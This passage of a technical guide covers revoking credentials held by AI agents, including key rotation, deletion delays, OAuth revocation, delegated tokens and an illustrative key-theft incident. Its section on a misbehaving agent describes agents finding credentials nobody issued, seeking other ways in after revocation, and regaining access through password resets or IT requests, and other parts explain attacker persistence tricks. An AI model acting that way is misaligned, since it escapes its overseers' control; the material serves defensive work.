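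An email to one person may not be enough for an agent that runs at night. The owner can also watch their own logs for the revocation. Google's automatic system disables keys under a recognizable account name, and Datadog's *Google Cloud exposed service account key* describes a monitoring rule that looks for that name. A similar rule could pause the agent's work and wake someone up.

### The cost of revoking too much

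The main argument against automatic revocation is that it can do more damage than the theft. JetStream Security's *LLM Keys Are Being Targeted. Are You Protected?* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a person, not a machine, decided to replace a company's keys. An employee at the company, a JetStream customer, asked Google's AI how to update Claude's command-line tools, followed a link to a fake site, and installed malware that stole several model keys, some of them shared by the whole team. The company replaced every model key its developers and agents used, which took a lot of working time and disrupted its production systems.

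JetStream Security gives no figures for the disruption, and it sells a key broker that would have made the replacement easier. Still, the case supports Anthropic's advice to use separate keys for development, testing and production, so that an owner can disable one without stopping the rest. The issuer's tools can also revoke more than necessary. According to Private DevOps (2026), GitHub's emergency control for organizations cancelled all of a user's credentials at once until 18 August 2026, when GitHub began letting administrators choose one type.

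A faulty detection rule can interrupt far more agents than revoking a shared key does. If an update to the detector makes every agent look unusual, a system that needs no human approval could suspend all 10,000 within minutes. The company can limit the damage by having the system stop and alert a person after it suspends, say, 20 agents in an hour for unusual behaviour. That limit shouldn't apply when the evidence is strong. After the Drift theft, revoking every customer's tokens at once was the right decision.

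### Overlapping keys

Most of the interruption comes from the gap between cancelling the old key and putting a new one in place. For planned changes, OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends that the owner revoke the old key only after checking that the replacement works. For leaks, GitHub's *Secret scanning* (2024) similarly suggests that owners consider rotating a secret before they report it, so that its cancellation doesn't break anything.

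Replacing a leaked key before revoking it is reasonable if the key leaked in a private chat among twenty colleagues. It is risky if the key is in public code, because thieves may use it within seconds, while the owner may take an hour to replace it. GitGuardian advises owners to find out which programs depend on a credential before they revoke it. This advice is much more useful if the owner lists those programs before any leak.

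A standby key would let the company revoke at once and still keep the agent running:

1. The company creates model keys A and B. The broker uses A, and B stays in a separate vault.
2. GitHub finds A in public code, and the provider disables it.
3. The agent's next request fails, and the broker confirms that the provider has disabled A because of a leak.
4. The broker fetches B and repeats the request.
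5. The owner finds out how A leaked and creates a new standby key.

If both keys are in the same file, a thief gets both. Somebody could also steal key B while it sits unused, so the company should check that nobody is calling the provider with it.

The broker should switch keys only when the old key has leaked. If the company has cut off the agent because an attacker took control of it through a hostile email, switching to key B would give the attacker access again. The broker should also switch only once before a person looks at the problem, because a thief who has taken over the broker would otherwise receive each new key.

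### Attackers who want a revocation

An attacker who can't steal from an agent may still want to stop it, and automatic revocation gives them new ways to do so:

| What the attacker does | What they need | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an issuer a false report of a leak | Nothing, if the issuer believes anyone | Check GitHub's signature, or require the credential itself |
| Reports or publishes a credential they have stolen | A working copy | Revoke it anyway, and use a standby |
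| Replays a retired refresh token | An old copy | Authenticate the caller before acting on the replay |
| Makes the agent behave oddly | A way to send it text | Limit the rate instead of revoking |

Proof of possession works well against false reports. For a certificate, a reporter can sign a message with the private key to prove they have it, without sending the key to anyone. A thief could still report a stolen credential to sabotage its owner, but the issuer should revoke that credential anyway, and the thief would lose access too.

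If the server rotates refresh tokens, anyone who finds a retired one in an old log and sends it to the server may cause the server to revoke the agent's current token. Without rotation, an expired token is useless to whoever finds it. The mailbox agent has some protection because each renewal also requires the client secret. The server should check the secret first and ignore a retired token from a caller who doesn't have it. A public client has no such secret, so its server has to rely on other evidence, such as proof that the caller holds the right private key.

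Strange behaviour is the easiest trigger to provoke because the mailbox agent accepts mail from anyone. If the company refuses to renew the agent's access after 600 calls in a day, a stranger can stop the agent by sending several hundred messages. The company should instead compare the number of calls with the number of messages, and slow the agent down if the queue grows. A stranger could use up a strict spending limit in the same way.

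### When a checker doesn't respond

The company also needs rules for when the issuer doesn't respond, whether because of an outage or an attack. It can set them by what a mistake would cost:

| Request | If the issuer doesn't respond |
|---|---|
| Read today's mail or open a ticket | Accept for up to 15 minutes after the last good answer |
| Search old mail | Refuse |
| Export customer records | Refuse |
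| Create or change a credential | Refuse |
| Anything from a suspended agent | Refuse |

With these rules, a thief who blocks the checker can read new mail and open tickets for at most 15 more minutes, and the agent can keep doing its main job through a short outage. The last row works only if each service has already received notice of the agent's suspension, through a lookup or a security event, and keeps it stored while it can't reach the issuer.

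A system should never revoke a credential because a check returned no answer. If the staff directory is down for ten minutes, a service can refuse risky requests until the directory comes back. If the system treated every missing owner as a former employee and revoked their agents' credentials, it would take the company far longer than ten minutes to ask all its managers for consent again.

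## What can still happen after a credential is revoked?

Suppose the company revokes the mailbox agent's credentials at 10:00. By then the agent has also been requesting refunds and passing foreign mail to a translation agent. The issuer records the revocation at once, but some of the agent's access can survive it:

| What can survive | Example | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The revoked credential | A server that hasn't heard of the revocation still accepts it | The news reaches every server |
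| Tokens made from it | The translation agent has a token of its own | That token expires, or somebody revokes it |
| Accepted work | A refund is waiting in a queue | The payment service checks again before it pays |
| Planted access | A thief has created a second key | Somebody finds the key and deletes it |
| The agent's other access | The agent has found a password in a file | Somebody stops the agent and changes the password |

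### How long deleted keys keep working

A large provider keeps copies of its records on many servers, and a deletion reaches some of them later than others. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, measured this delay for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials, Leon created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. Leon also tested two other types of Google credential, and cites earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae on AWS:

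| Deleted credential | How long it kept working |
|---|---|
| Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of 16 |
| Newer Google key for Gemini | About 1 minute |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds |
| AWS access key | About 4 seconds |

Access faded unevenly. One minute after the deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another, probably because each request could reach either a server that had registered the deletion or one that hadn't. A thief can still do things with the credential when most requests fail. At the decoy thieves' rate of 34 calls a second, a 5% success rate would let through nearly two every second.

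In a second experiment, Leon sent requests from machines in three regions. Over the whole period, the median success rate was 22% from Asia and about 49% from the United States and Europe. A refused test call from the company's own office therefore doesn't prove that a key has stopped working everywhere.

Google's console removes a deleted key from view and tells the owner that it no longer works. Requests made with any deleted key can appear under a single "unknown" label, so an investigator can't easily tell a thief from an old program that still uses another deleted key. Leon recommends treating a deletion as a 30-minute operation and watching the key's usage during that time. A thief could send requests faster than Leon did, so 30 minutes may not cover the worst case.

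Google at first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report on 22 May 2026 and gave it top priority, so the delay may be shorter now. The results for Google's other credentials suggest that a shorter delay is possible.

Slow deletion also undermines short-lived keys. If a program creates a Google API key for a five-minute task and deletes it as soon as the task ends, the key might work for 28 minutes.

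If a revoked credential keeps working for even a few seconds, an intruder may be able to use it to create another one. Agavriloae found that a deleted AWS key could still do this for four seconds. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* adds that changes to permissions in AWS also take a few seconds to spread, so an intruder with the right permissions could in theory notice a new restriction and remove it before it takes effect. The company can prevent this by setting the restriction somewhere the intruder can't edit it, such as in a rule for the whole organization instead of one account.

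### What the OAuth standards promise

OAuth has a standard way to revoke a token, which Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, define. The mailbox agent's software would send a request like this one:

```
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Authorization: Basic [the agent's client ID and secret]
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

token=[the agent's refresh token]&token_type_hint=refresh_token
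```

The server checks that it issued the token to the client requesting revocation, then invalidates the token. According to the standard, this happens immediately, although the invalidation may reach some servers later than others.

The effect of revocation depends on which token the company sends to the server. A server that follows the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, and when it revokes one, it should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant if it can. If the company sends only the access token, the refresh token may stay valid, and a thief with the refresh token and client secret can immediately get a new access token.

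The company can't tell from a code 200 reply whether the server revoked the token, because the server also returns 200 when the token it received was invalid. If a faulty script cuts off the last character of the refresh token, the company could get a 200 while the real token keeps working. If the server returns code 503, the company must assume the token still exists and try again later.

Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote the standard mainly so that applications could clean up after a user logs out or uninstalls them, and they say it isn't generally meant as a defence against theft. Only the application that received a token can revoke it this way, so a security team that wants to cut off forty agents from forty vendors would need each vendor's help.

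Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes a request for that situation. An identity provider or a security tool names a user, and the authorization server has to revoke all of that user's refresh tokens:

```
POST /global-token-revocation HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.example.com
Content-Type: application/json
Authorization: Bearer [a signed token from the identity provider]

{ "sub_id": { "format": "email", "email": "manager@example.com" } }
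```

| | OAuth token revocation | Global Token Revocation draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | The application that received the token | An outside party that the server trusts |
| What the request names | One token | One user |
| Access tokens | The server should be able to revoke them | The server should revoke them if it can |
| Meaning of a success code | The token is invalid, but some servers may not know yet | The server has started revoking |
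| Notice of completion | None | Optional |

The optional notice uses the security events described earlier, but in the opposite direction. Once the authorization server has finished, it sends a session-revoked event back to whoever requested the revocation. This would help a company that wants every session to end before it restores a system. But a server can report success without revoking any access tokens, because Parecki accepts that revoking them may not be feasible when services verify tokens offline.

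The draft works well when an employee leaves or a thief takes over her whole account. It is too broad for one bad agent, because the support manager would lose every application connected to that server and have to log in again. It also creates a powerful new credential, since a thief who can send these requests can log out many people. The draft is still only a proposal with no formal standing at the IETF, and Parecki's latest version expired in August 2026.

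### Tokens further down the chain

The translation agent got its token because the mailbox agent asked for help, and it may have obtained another token for a glossary service. Revoking the mailbox agent's token doesn't change either of them. There are several ways to reach them:

| Method | What the service checks | How long a derived token can survive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | The date in the token | Until it expires | Constant renewals |
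| Parent lookups | Every grant above the token | Almost no time | A delay that grows with the chain |
| Status list | The token's entry in a downloaded list | Until the service fetches a new list | The issuer must know which tokens to mark |
| Accumulator | Evidence attached to the token | Until the service fetches the new published value | Complex cryptography |
| Heartbeat | Recent proof that the parent agent is live | Until the last proof is too old | A crash of the parent stops every agent below it |

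Short expiry needs no record of who passed authority to whom, so it works even for forgotten tokens. But lifetimes can add up along a chain of agents. Suppose every token lasts five minutes and each issuer checks only the signature and date of the token it receives. Just before the mailbox agent's token expires, the translation agent exchanges it for a new five-minute token, and the next agent does the same. In a chain of four tokens, the last could expire nearly 20 minutes after the revocation. If no issuer lets a token outlast the one it came from, all four expire within five minutes of the revocation.

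Subramanian and Sengupta describe parent lookups, which let the company cut the chain at any point. Each token refers to the one above it, and the service follows these references up to the original grant. If the company revokes the translation agent's token, the glossary token fails too, while the mailbox agent keeps working. The service must be able to reach every issuer on the way up, including those at other companies.

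A status list holds one bit for each token, and each token gives its own position in the list:

```
"status": {
  "status_list": {
    "idx": 4127,
    "uri": "https://auth.example.com/statuslists/1"
  }
}
```

The service downloads the list and refuses the token if bit 4127 is set to 1. Parecki suggests such lists for tokens that services otherwise verify offline. A list for a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression, so a service can fetch it every minute instead of sending a query about each token. The list doesn't show which tokens came from which grant, so the issuer needs its own record that the translation agent's token descends from the mailbox agent's. It then has to mark both on the list. If another company issued the translation agent's token, that company has to mark it.

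The accumulator mentioned earlier would replace the list with a single published value. In many designs, that value changes whenever the issuer removes a token, so every remaining agent needs new proof that its own token is still valid. With 10,000 agents, revoking one token could require 9,999 updates. Accumulators make more sense where privacy matters, because a service that checks a token against one learns nothing about the other tokens.

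*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) discusses heartbeat-bound credentials, which an agent can use only while it keeps receiving proof that its parent is live. If the proof has to be less than a minute old, revoking the parent stops the agent within about a minute, provided the clocks and keys are reliable.

For most companies, the best starting point is to issue short-lived credentials that can't outlast their parent, because this doesn't depend on anyone else's records. A status list is a sensible addition if the company runs the issuer and can't wait a few minutes for a credential to expire. Subramanian and Sengupta give no measurements for accumulators, so there is little reason yet to choose accumulators over a list.

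### Which agents should lose access

Cancelling everything further down the chain can go too far. Suppose the billing agent also uses the translation agent:

```
company -> mailbox agent -> translation agent -> glossary service
company -> billing agent -> translation agent
```

If the company withdraws only the mailbox agent's permission to use the translation agent, billing should still be able to get its letters translated. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result. They treat each delegation as a link in a graph, and an agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point. For a withdrawn link *e* in a graph *G*:

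```
T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})
```

Here reach(G) is the set of agents with authority before the withdrawal, and reach(G \ {e}) is the set that still has it afterwards. The agents to cut off are those in the first set but not the second. In the example there are none, because a path through the billing agent remains.

Two simpler rules don't work as well. A rule that cancels everything below the withdrawn link goes too far, because it cuts off the translation agent and the glossary service, and billing stops too. A rule that covers only the company's own systems can leave access in place that should have ended. If the mailbox agent were the only one using the translation agent, and the glossary service belonged to another company, this rule would cut off the translation agent but leave the glossary service active.

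Withdrawing several links at once causes a less obvious error. Suppose the company withdraws both links to the translation agent, the mailbox agent's link and the billing link, during an incident, and its software works out the effect of each withdrawal separately. Withdrawing either link alone would cut off nobody, because the other would remain, so the software leaves the translation agent active even though nobody authorizes it any more. In random graphs, checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches that Liu, Yu and Jiang sampled.

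They also replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. Across 1,960 withdrawals, cancelling everything below the link was right 35.7% of the time, and staying within one organization was right 49% of the time. VERA was right every time, as expected, since its own definition sets the right answer. The error rates of the simpler rules are more informative, though they depend on how often the chosen workflows share agents. In 18 workflow graphs from other developers' published applications, cancelling everything below the link was wrong for 54.9% of the links.

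VERA assumes that one valid path is enough, so a company that requires two managers to approve an agent would need a different rule. If a thief has the translation agent's own key, the company should cut that agent off entirely, whatever other permissions it has. VERA determines only who should lose access. Other software has to deliver that decision, and VERA doesn't deal with jobs the translation agent accepted from the mailbox agent before the withdrawal.

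### Work that a service has already accepted

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give a case in which every usual sign suggests that a task has stopped, and it still has an effect. In terms of the mailbox agent, it could go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:58 | The agent puts a refund request in a queue, and the payment service reserves the money |
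| 10:00 | The company cancels the task and gets a confirmation |
| 10:01 | The company revokes the agent's token |
| 10:02 | The agent's process exits |
| 10:05 | A remote worker takes the request from the queue and pays the refund |

Nothing has malfunctioned. The queue accepted the request while the agent still had authority, and the worker uses its own credential, which is still valid. The payment service doesn't check the agent's token again before it pays. The confirmation at 10:00 doesn't guarantee that all the underlying work has ended, because MCP and A2A, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, both treat cancellation as a request to stop.

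The company could disable the worker, but other departments may depend on it. Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that stops only the work that depends on the withdrawn authority. In simplified form:

1. Every grant of authority has a version number, and every job records the version it relies on. The mailbox agent's refund relies on version 1.
2. The company retires version 1 in a permanent record. From then on, nobody can issue a token or delegate work under it. Zhu and Wang call this the "cut".
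3. Each service that can cause an effect installs a "fence", a rule that refuses any job under version 1 from that moment on.
4. Each service reports the version 1 jobs that it accepted before its fence, with a receipt for each.
5. The company matches every message sent between services with exactly one record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
6. Shared work can continue only if somebody explicitly moves it to another valid grant, for the same operation and with no wider effects.

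If the payment service installs the fence at 10:03, the fence blocks the refund that the worker attempts at 10:05, even though the worker's own credential is still valid. If the worker pays at 10:02 instead, the refund stands and the company gets a receipt for it. Each service uses its own log to decide whether a job came before or after its fence, so companies don't have to compare their clocks.

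The matching in step 5 keeps a refund from being missed while it is in transit between the queue and the worker. The queue might report that it is empty just after sending the message, and the worker might report that it has no jobs just before receiving it. Both reports would be correct even though the refund is still pending.

The procedure ends in one of three verdicts: the old authority can't cause anything new, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient. If a service doesn't reply, the verdict stays "insufficient" however long the company waits. Step 6 covers the question VERA leaves open. The translation agent may keep working for billing, but still having some valid permission doesn't entitle it to finish the mailbox agent's old jobs.

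In their tests, Zhu and Wang scheduled an effect before they intervened, then tried to stop it in different ways:

| What they did | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted both times |
| Made the cut without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Made the cut and installed the fence | 2 | Refused both times |
| Restarted the system after the cut and fence | 1 | Refused |
| Used a process that had started before the cut | 1 | Refused |

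These runs belong to a suite of 17 cases, all of which ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separate checking program gave matching results for all 17 and rejected all 44 altered records, even though Zhu and Wang had recomputed the hashes so that each record looked intact.

The results show that the program follows its design and that the fence is what stops the late effect. They give little evidence of how well the method would work between real companies. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases, the program and the checker, and the effects were harmless entries in a local file, with no live providers involved. They argued from the standards that revoking a token or ending a process isn't enough, but they did not measure either one.

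The larger obstacle is that every service has to cooperate. If a mail provider doesn't offer a fence, the company can't install one there, and the verdict for that provider would stay at "insufficient". But the company can still use the main idea in systems it controls. Its payment service could store the version number with each refund and compare it with the current one immediately before paying, which would protect against late refunds even if no other service takes part.

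### When a revocation is complete

A fence or a revocation order has an effect only where it arrives. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide its journey into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has queued a message about it |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message |
| C3 | The receiver has stored it |
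| C4 | Every gateway has begun refusing the agent and has confirmed this |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred during a set period |

A gateway here is a program that controls which of an agent's calls may reach a tool. Liu, Yu and Zhang ran eight of them on Amazon's cloud, together with two receivers that each passed revocations on to four gateways. They blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways but left everything else working. That receiver acknowledged and stored each revocation, so delivery appeared complete to the sender, but none of the revocations reached the receiver's four gateways.

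Of 225 calls that the gateways should have refused, 112 succeeded, and each one changed a file or a database. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds and in 30 more rounds on a second set of machines. After the researchers restored the connection, no more calls got through.

The cut-off receiver served half the gateways, which happened to handle 112 of the calls, about half the total. That figure depends on the experiment's layout, so it doesn't estimate how often revocations fail in practice, and running 60 identical rounds doesn't change that. The experiment does show that real, unauthorized changes can occur even when a message is stored, because the researchers checked the files and the database directly instead of relying on the gateways' reports.

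Another test used an agent that chose its own next step, and its access was revoked after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and all of them failed. When the revocation message stopped at the receiver, the agent made 344 calls and 145 changes. An agent may soon give up when its calls are refused, but a missed revocation lets it carry on with its task, which can lead to a lot of activity. The agent used a small, older model and completed only 4 of 60 tasks, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to today's agents.

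Adding polling as a second delivery route doesn't automatically repair the fault, although polling worked in the researchers' tests. The sender treats an acknowledged event as delivered and no longer provides it to a receiver that polls. The company should therefore resend a revocation when a gateway fails to confirm it, even if the receiver has acknowledged it.

Stage C5 can also miss queued work. If the company watches for one hour and sees no effect, it still doesn't know whether a refund that the agent scheduled for next month will go through.

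The three papers cover different parts of the problem, and a company might need all of them:

| Source | What it determines | What it relies on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VERA* | Which agents should lose access | Somebody delivers the decision | Replayed workflows and published application code |
| *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* | Whether every gateway enforced the decision | A full list of gateways and calls | Real changes on two sets of 16 cloud machines |
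| Zhu and Wang | Whether earlier work can still have an effect | Every service can install a fence | 17 scripted cases with no live providers |

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* makes the most modest main claim and has the best evidence for it. Zhu and Wang's procedure would give the strongest assurance, but it needs the most cooperation and has had the least realistic testing.

### Access planted before the revocation

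A thief who expects to lose a stolen credential can use it to create another one. In the October 2026 campaign involving ConnectWise, which sells software to IT service providers, attackers planted new secrets that expire in 2028. Each could work for at least 14 months unless somebody deleted it. Revoking the stolen credential doesn't affect these secrets, because the issuer treats each one as a separate, valid credential.

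Intruders can plant a user account as well as a key. Datadog Security Labs' *Tales from the cloud trenches* describes an incident in which intruders added credentials and roles to a cloud environment and created a new user. Somebody later signed in as that user with just a password. In Sysdig's case, the intruder created an administrator's key.

CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* explains that an intruder with the right permissions can also use a stolen AWS key to start a separate sign-in session, which keeps working after the owner deactivates the key. CrowdStrike advises attaching a deny-all rule to the affected user, which works because the session's permissions still depend on the user's. It warns that containment is much harder, and may not always be possible, if the stolen key belongs to the account's root user, which has unlimited rights.

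Rotating a stolen secret can leave in place other secrets that the thief has added. Suppose a thief steals an application's only client secret and uses the application's access to add a second. The company creates a third secret, moves the agent to it and deletes the first. The agent works and the stolen secret fails, but the thief still has access through the second. The company should delete every secret except the new one.

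The search for planted access has to start from the date of the theft. METR's thief had about 21 days between the theft and the alarm. A company in that position would have to review every key, user, role, session and scheduled job that the stolen identity created in those three weeks, and then whatever those new identities created in turn. If it kept its logs for only 14 days, it would have no record of the first week and would have to compare everything that exists now with a list of what should exist.

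The order in which the company removes access also matters. If it deletes a planted key while the stolen credential still works, the thief can plant another. If it revokes the stolen credential but leaves the planted key until the next day, the thief can use that key overnight. The safest approach is to restrict all the affected identities at once and then determine which are legitimate, although this interrupts more of the company's own programs.

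### When the agent itself is the concern

If the agent itself is misbehaving, perhaps because of a hostile email or because it is pursuing its goal in a way nobody wanted, revoking a credential removes only the access its issuer controls. The agent may also have found credentials that nobody gave it, as agents did in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The company knows which credentials it issued to the mailbox agent, but may not know which others the agent has read. It should assume that the agent could have any secret in the files, messages and systems it can reach, including passwords that customers have emailed to the support mailbox. The company can't revoke those passwords itself and would have to warn the customers.

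Revocation doesn't stop the agent from running. The agent can still use services that need no credential, and programs it has started elsewhere may keep running. Any data it has read stays in its memory or wherever it has copied that data. If its model runs on the company's own machines, the agent can keep planning without a model key.

Stopping a misbehaving agent before revoking its credentials, or at the same time, is safer because an agent that loses access while running may look for another way in. In the test by Liu, Yu and Zhang, the agent made few calls after its access ended, but it was a weak agent doing routine work, so the result is poor evidence about a capable one. The company should also block the agent's network connections and keep a copy of its memory and files, which may show what other credentials it had.

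Other people may also go on trusting the agent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI agents, revocation ends the agent's actual authority, but at common law the company can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith without knowing about the revocation. For example, an agent may have been ordering spare parts from a supplier by email. If the supplier accepts an order at 10:30, after the revocation, but doesn't hear about the revocation until noon, the company may have to pay. Under the proposal, a system would record when the notice reached each business partner, so that everyone could see how long the risk lasted. A company without such a system can at least email its regular suppliers.

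### What a defender may claim

After a revocation, managers and customers usually want to hear that the access is gone. The company can seldom prove that in general, but it can prove narrower statements:

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| We have revoked the credential | The issuer's record |
| These services no longer accept it | A confirmation from each one, or refused test calls from several regions for longer than the known delay |
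| Tokens made from it no longer work | A complete list with each token revoked, or enough time for the longest-lived one to expire |
| Work it started can't take effect | A fence at each service, or an inspection of every queue and schedule |
| We have removed what the thief added | A review of everything created since the theft |
| The agent can't act | Proof that it has stopped, with no copies or helper programs still running |

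For the mailbox agent, an honest record might look like this:

```
10:00   stopped the agent and blocked its network access
10:01   revoked the refresh token; replaced the client secret
10:02   ticketing system confirmed that it refuses the agent
10:20   inspected the refund queue; cancelled 3 refunds
        1 refund had already gone out
10:59   last access token for Gmail expired
16:00   reviewed all credentials created since the theft; deleted 1
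open    translation company has not confirmed
        42 customers' passwords were in the mailbox
```

The company can conclude from this record that the ticketing system refuses the agent, that the agent's access to Gmail had ended by 10:59, and that one refund went out. It found and deleted one planted credential but can't rule out others. The incident may not be over, because the translation company might still be accepting an old token and somebody could be trying the customers' passwords.

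## How would a working deployment be built and run?

An incident is much easier to handle if the company has already decided who owns each credential, what would stop working without it and who may cancel it. Suppose the company rebuilds the mailbox agent with this in mind. The company has moved its tickets to an outside service that accepts only a static key, and the agent now also saves customers' attachments in a cloud store. The model key stays in a broker and keeps its $300 monthly cap. All the settings, times and counts for this deployment are illustrative.

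### Settings for the three services

| Illustrative setting | Mailbox | Cloud store | Ticketing service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | OAuth, through the broker | Workload identity | Static key, through the broker |
| Lifetime | 1 hour for access tokens; 90 days for the permission | 1 hour | 30 days |
| Permissions | Read today's mail | Add files to one folder | Open and update tickets |
| Limit | 600 messages a day | 2 GB a day | 20 calls a minute |
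| Owner | Support manager | Head of cloud operations | Head of support engineering |
| Trigger | The manager leaves or doesn't confirm the agent | The agent's program or tools change | Somebody tries the decoy stored beside the key |
| Response | Finish the current ticket, then revoke | Issue no new credential until a review | Disable the key and switch to a standby |

Google sets the lifetime of the mailbox's access tokens, so the company can choose only how long the manager's permission lasts. If she has to confirm the agent every 90 days, she will probably still consider the decision each time, and a forgotten agent will lose access within about three months. Google may not set an end date for the refresh token, so a scheduled program has to revoke it when she doesn't confirm. The limit of 600 messages is three times the normal traffic. The broker slows the agent down above that limit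 instead of stopping it, because otherwise any stranger could stop the agent by sending enough mail.

A thief with the refresh token and client secret could bypass the broker and read old mail too. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), NIST draft IR 8587, recommends extra protection for refresh tokens that programs use, including detecting stolen tokens and registering the devices that may present them. The company can't make Google register the broker, but it can compare the broker's records with whatever access log Google provides and investigate any request that the broker didn't make.

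For the cloud store, Galluzzo and Regenscheid generally recommend access tokens that last no more than one hour. A five-minute lifetime would leave the agent only 2.5 minutes to retry a failed renewal. The agent can add files but can't read or delete them, so a thief with its credential could fill the folder but couldn't take any attachments. If the program changes, the company lets the current credential expire while someone reviews the change.

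The ticketing key is the weakest of the three credentials. The broker makes it practical to replace the key every 30 days, but this won't stop a thief who acts within seconds. The service's narrowest role for opening tickets also lets the holder create forwarding rules, which send a copy of every new ticket to another address, and the company can't remove that permission. The service enforces the limit of 20 calls a minute, because a limit in the broker wouldn't affect a thief who calls the service directly. Galluzzo and Regenscheid also recommend accepting calls only from known addresses, which this service doesn't support.

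The decoy is a fake cloud key in the same vault entry as the ticketing key. The agent can't read the vault, so an alert almost certainly means somebody has copied the entry. The company therefore lets the broker switch to a standby key without waiting for a person.

### A stolen ticketing key, minute by minute

An engineer exports the vault entry to a laptop while testing a replacement key and forgets to delete the file. At 01:40 one night, malware copies it. The illustrative incident then goes as follows:

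| Time | Event | Budget for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:00 | The thief tries both keys; only the ticketing key works | |
| 02:14:15 | The thief creates a forwarding rule | |
| 02:14:20 | The decoy alert reaches the company's response program | 1 minute |
| 02:14:30 | The program disables the ticketing key, holds new tickets in a queue and calls the engineer on duty | 1 minute |
| 02:15:30 | Test calls from several regions confirm that the service refuses the key | 5 minutes |
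| 02:17:00 | The broker fetches the standby key from a second vault and tests it | 5 minutes |
| 02:18:00 | The agent resumes work, starting with the queue | 2 minutes |
| 02:30:00 | The engineer on duty starts searching the service's logs | 20 minutes |
| 03:20:00 | The engineer finds the forwarding rule and deletes it | 2 hours |
| 03:40:00 | The engineer finds nothing else, revokes the old key permanently and creates a new standby | 30 minutes |

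The thief can use the key for 90 seconds. At 20 calls a minute, that allows about 30 calls, compared with 3,060 at the decoy thieves' rate of 34 a second. The program disables the key rather than deleting it because requests made with a deleted key can be harder to trace.

The company meets every budget, but the thief still gets about eight tickets. The agent resumes at 02:18 and the forwarding rule works until 03:20, so the thief receives tickets for 62 minutes, at an average rate of about eight an hour.

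The company could prevent this by having the response program disable everything the stolen key created, apart from tickets, before the agent resumes. The agent has no reason to create forwarding rules, so disabling one is unlikely to interrupt anyone's work. The program wouldn't disable access the thief created by another route, so a person still has to search the logs.

After the alert arrives, this search is probably the slowest step in most cases. Software can disable a key or fetch a standby in seconds, but a person has to decide whether each new account belongs to a colleague or a thief, and then check what it has created. Detection can take much longer than any of these steps, as METR's three weeks show. If this thief had ignored the decoy, the ticketing key might have kept working until it was next replaced.

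The engineer also has to find out how the key leaked. Each vault entry has its own decoy, so the alert identifies the entry, and the engineer can use the vault's records to trace the leak to the laptop. The company then has to replace every other secret on that laptop.

### Who can restore access

If an agent can change the issuer's records, it can undo its own suspension. The company therefore runs the issuer and the response program on separate machines, under administrator accounts that neither the agent nor the broker can use. The issuer also relies on the staff directory, the project record and the list of approved tools when it renews a credential, so the agent can't edit those either.

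If password resets for the ticketing service's administrator account go to the support mailbox, the agent could regain access after its key is revoked. It could read the reset message, take over the account and create a new key. A thief with access to the mailbox could do the same. The company should send these resets to a mailbox the agent can't read.

An agent that opens tickets could also ask the IT department to restore its access, and the request might look routine. In this deployment, one person can suspend an agent, but two have to check the incident record and approve its return. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a similar rule for handling keys manually, especially long-lived or valuable ones. Requiring two people can delay recovery from a false alarm at night. That delay is acceptable for a support mailbox, but a hospital might need a second person on call.

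The issuer's signing key needs the most protection, because a thief who copies it can create valid tokens for any agent. Galluzzo says in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a stolen signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with, since forged tokens look legitimate. Galluzzo and Regenscheid would require hardware protection for signing keys in all but low-risk government systems. They also recommend a maximum period of use:

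| Where the issuer runs | Longest recommended use of a signing key |
|---|---|
| At a cloud provider, with one key for several customers | 30 days |
| At a cloud provider, with a separate key for each customer | 3 months |
| On the organization's own premises | 1 year |

The mailbox agent's issuer runs on the company's own premises, so the draft would allow it to use the same signing key for a year. The company chooses three months because its software can replace the key automatically. For a short time after each change, services accept tokens signed with either key, so that those signed just before the change still work. The company then destroys every copy of the old key, including those in backups. If a token later arrives with the old key's identifier, either a program has the wrong settings or somebody is trying to use a stolen key.

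### When the issuer is down

An outage at the company's issuer affects only the cloud store, because Google issues the mailbox's tokens and the ticketing key is static. If the issuer fails just before a renewal, the agent loses access to the store 30 minutes later. The agent can still open tickets, and it puts the attachments in an encrypted queue that holds one day's files. Support staff may have to wait for an attachment, but the company doesn't need an emergency key for a short outage.

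For a longer outage, two administrators can create a temporary credential directly with the cloud provider. It can only add files to the same folder, and it expires after four hours. Nobody can steal it beforehand because it doesn't exist until the administrators create it. They must be able to log in without the failed issuer, so the company keeps two hardware login keys in separate safes. Any use of either key alerts the whole security team.

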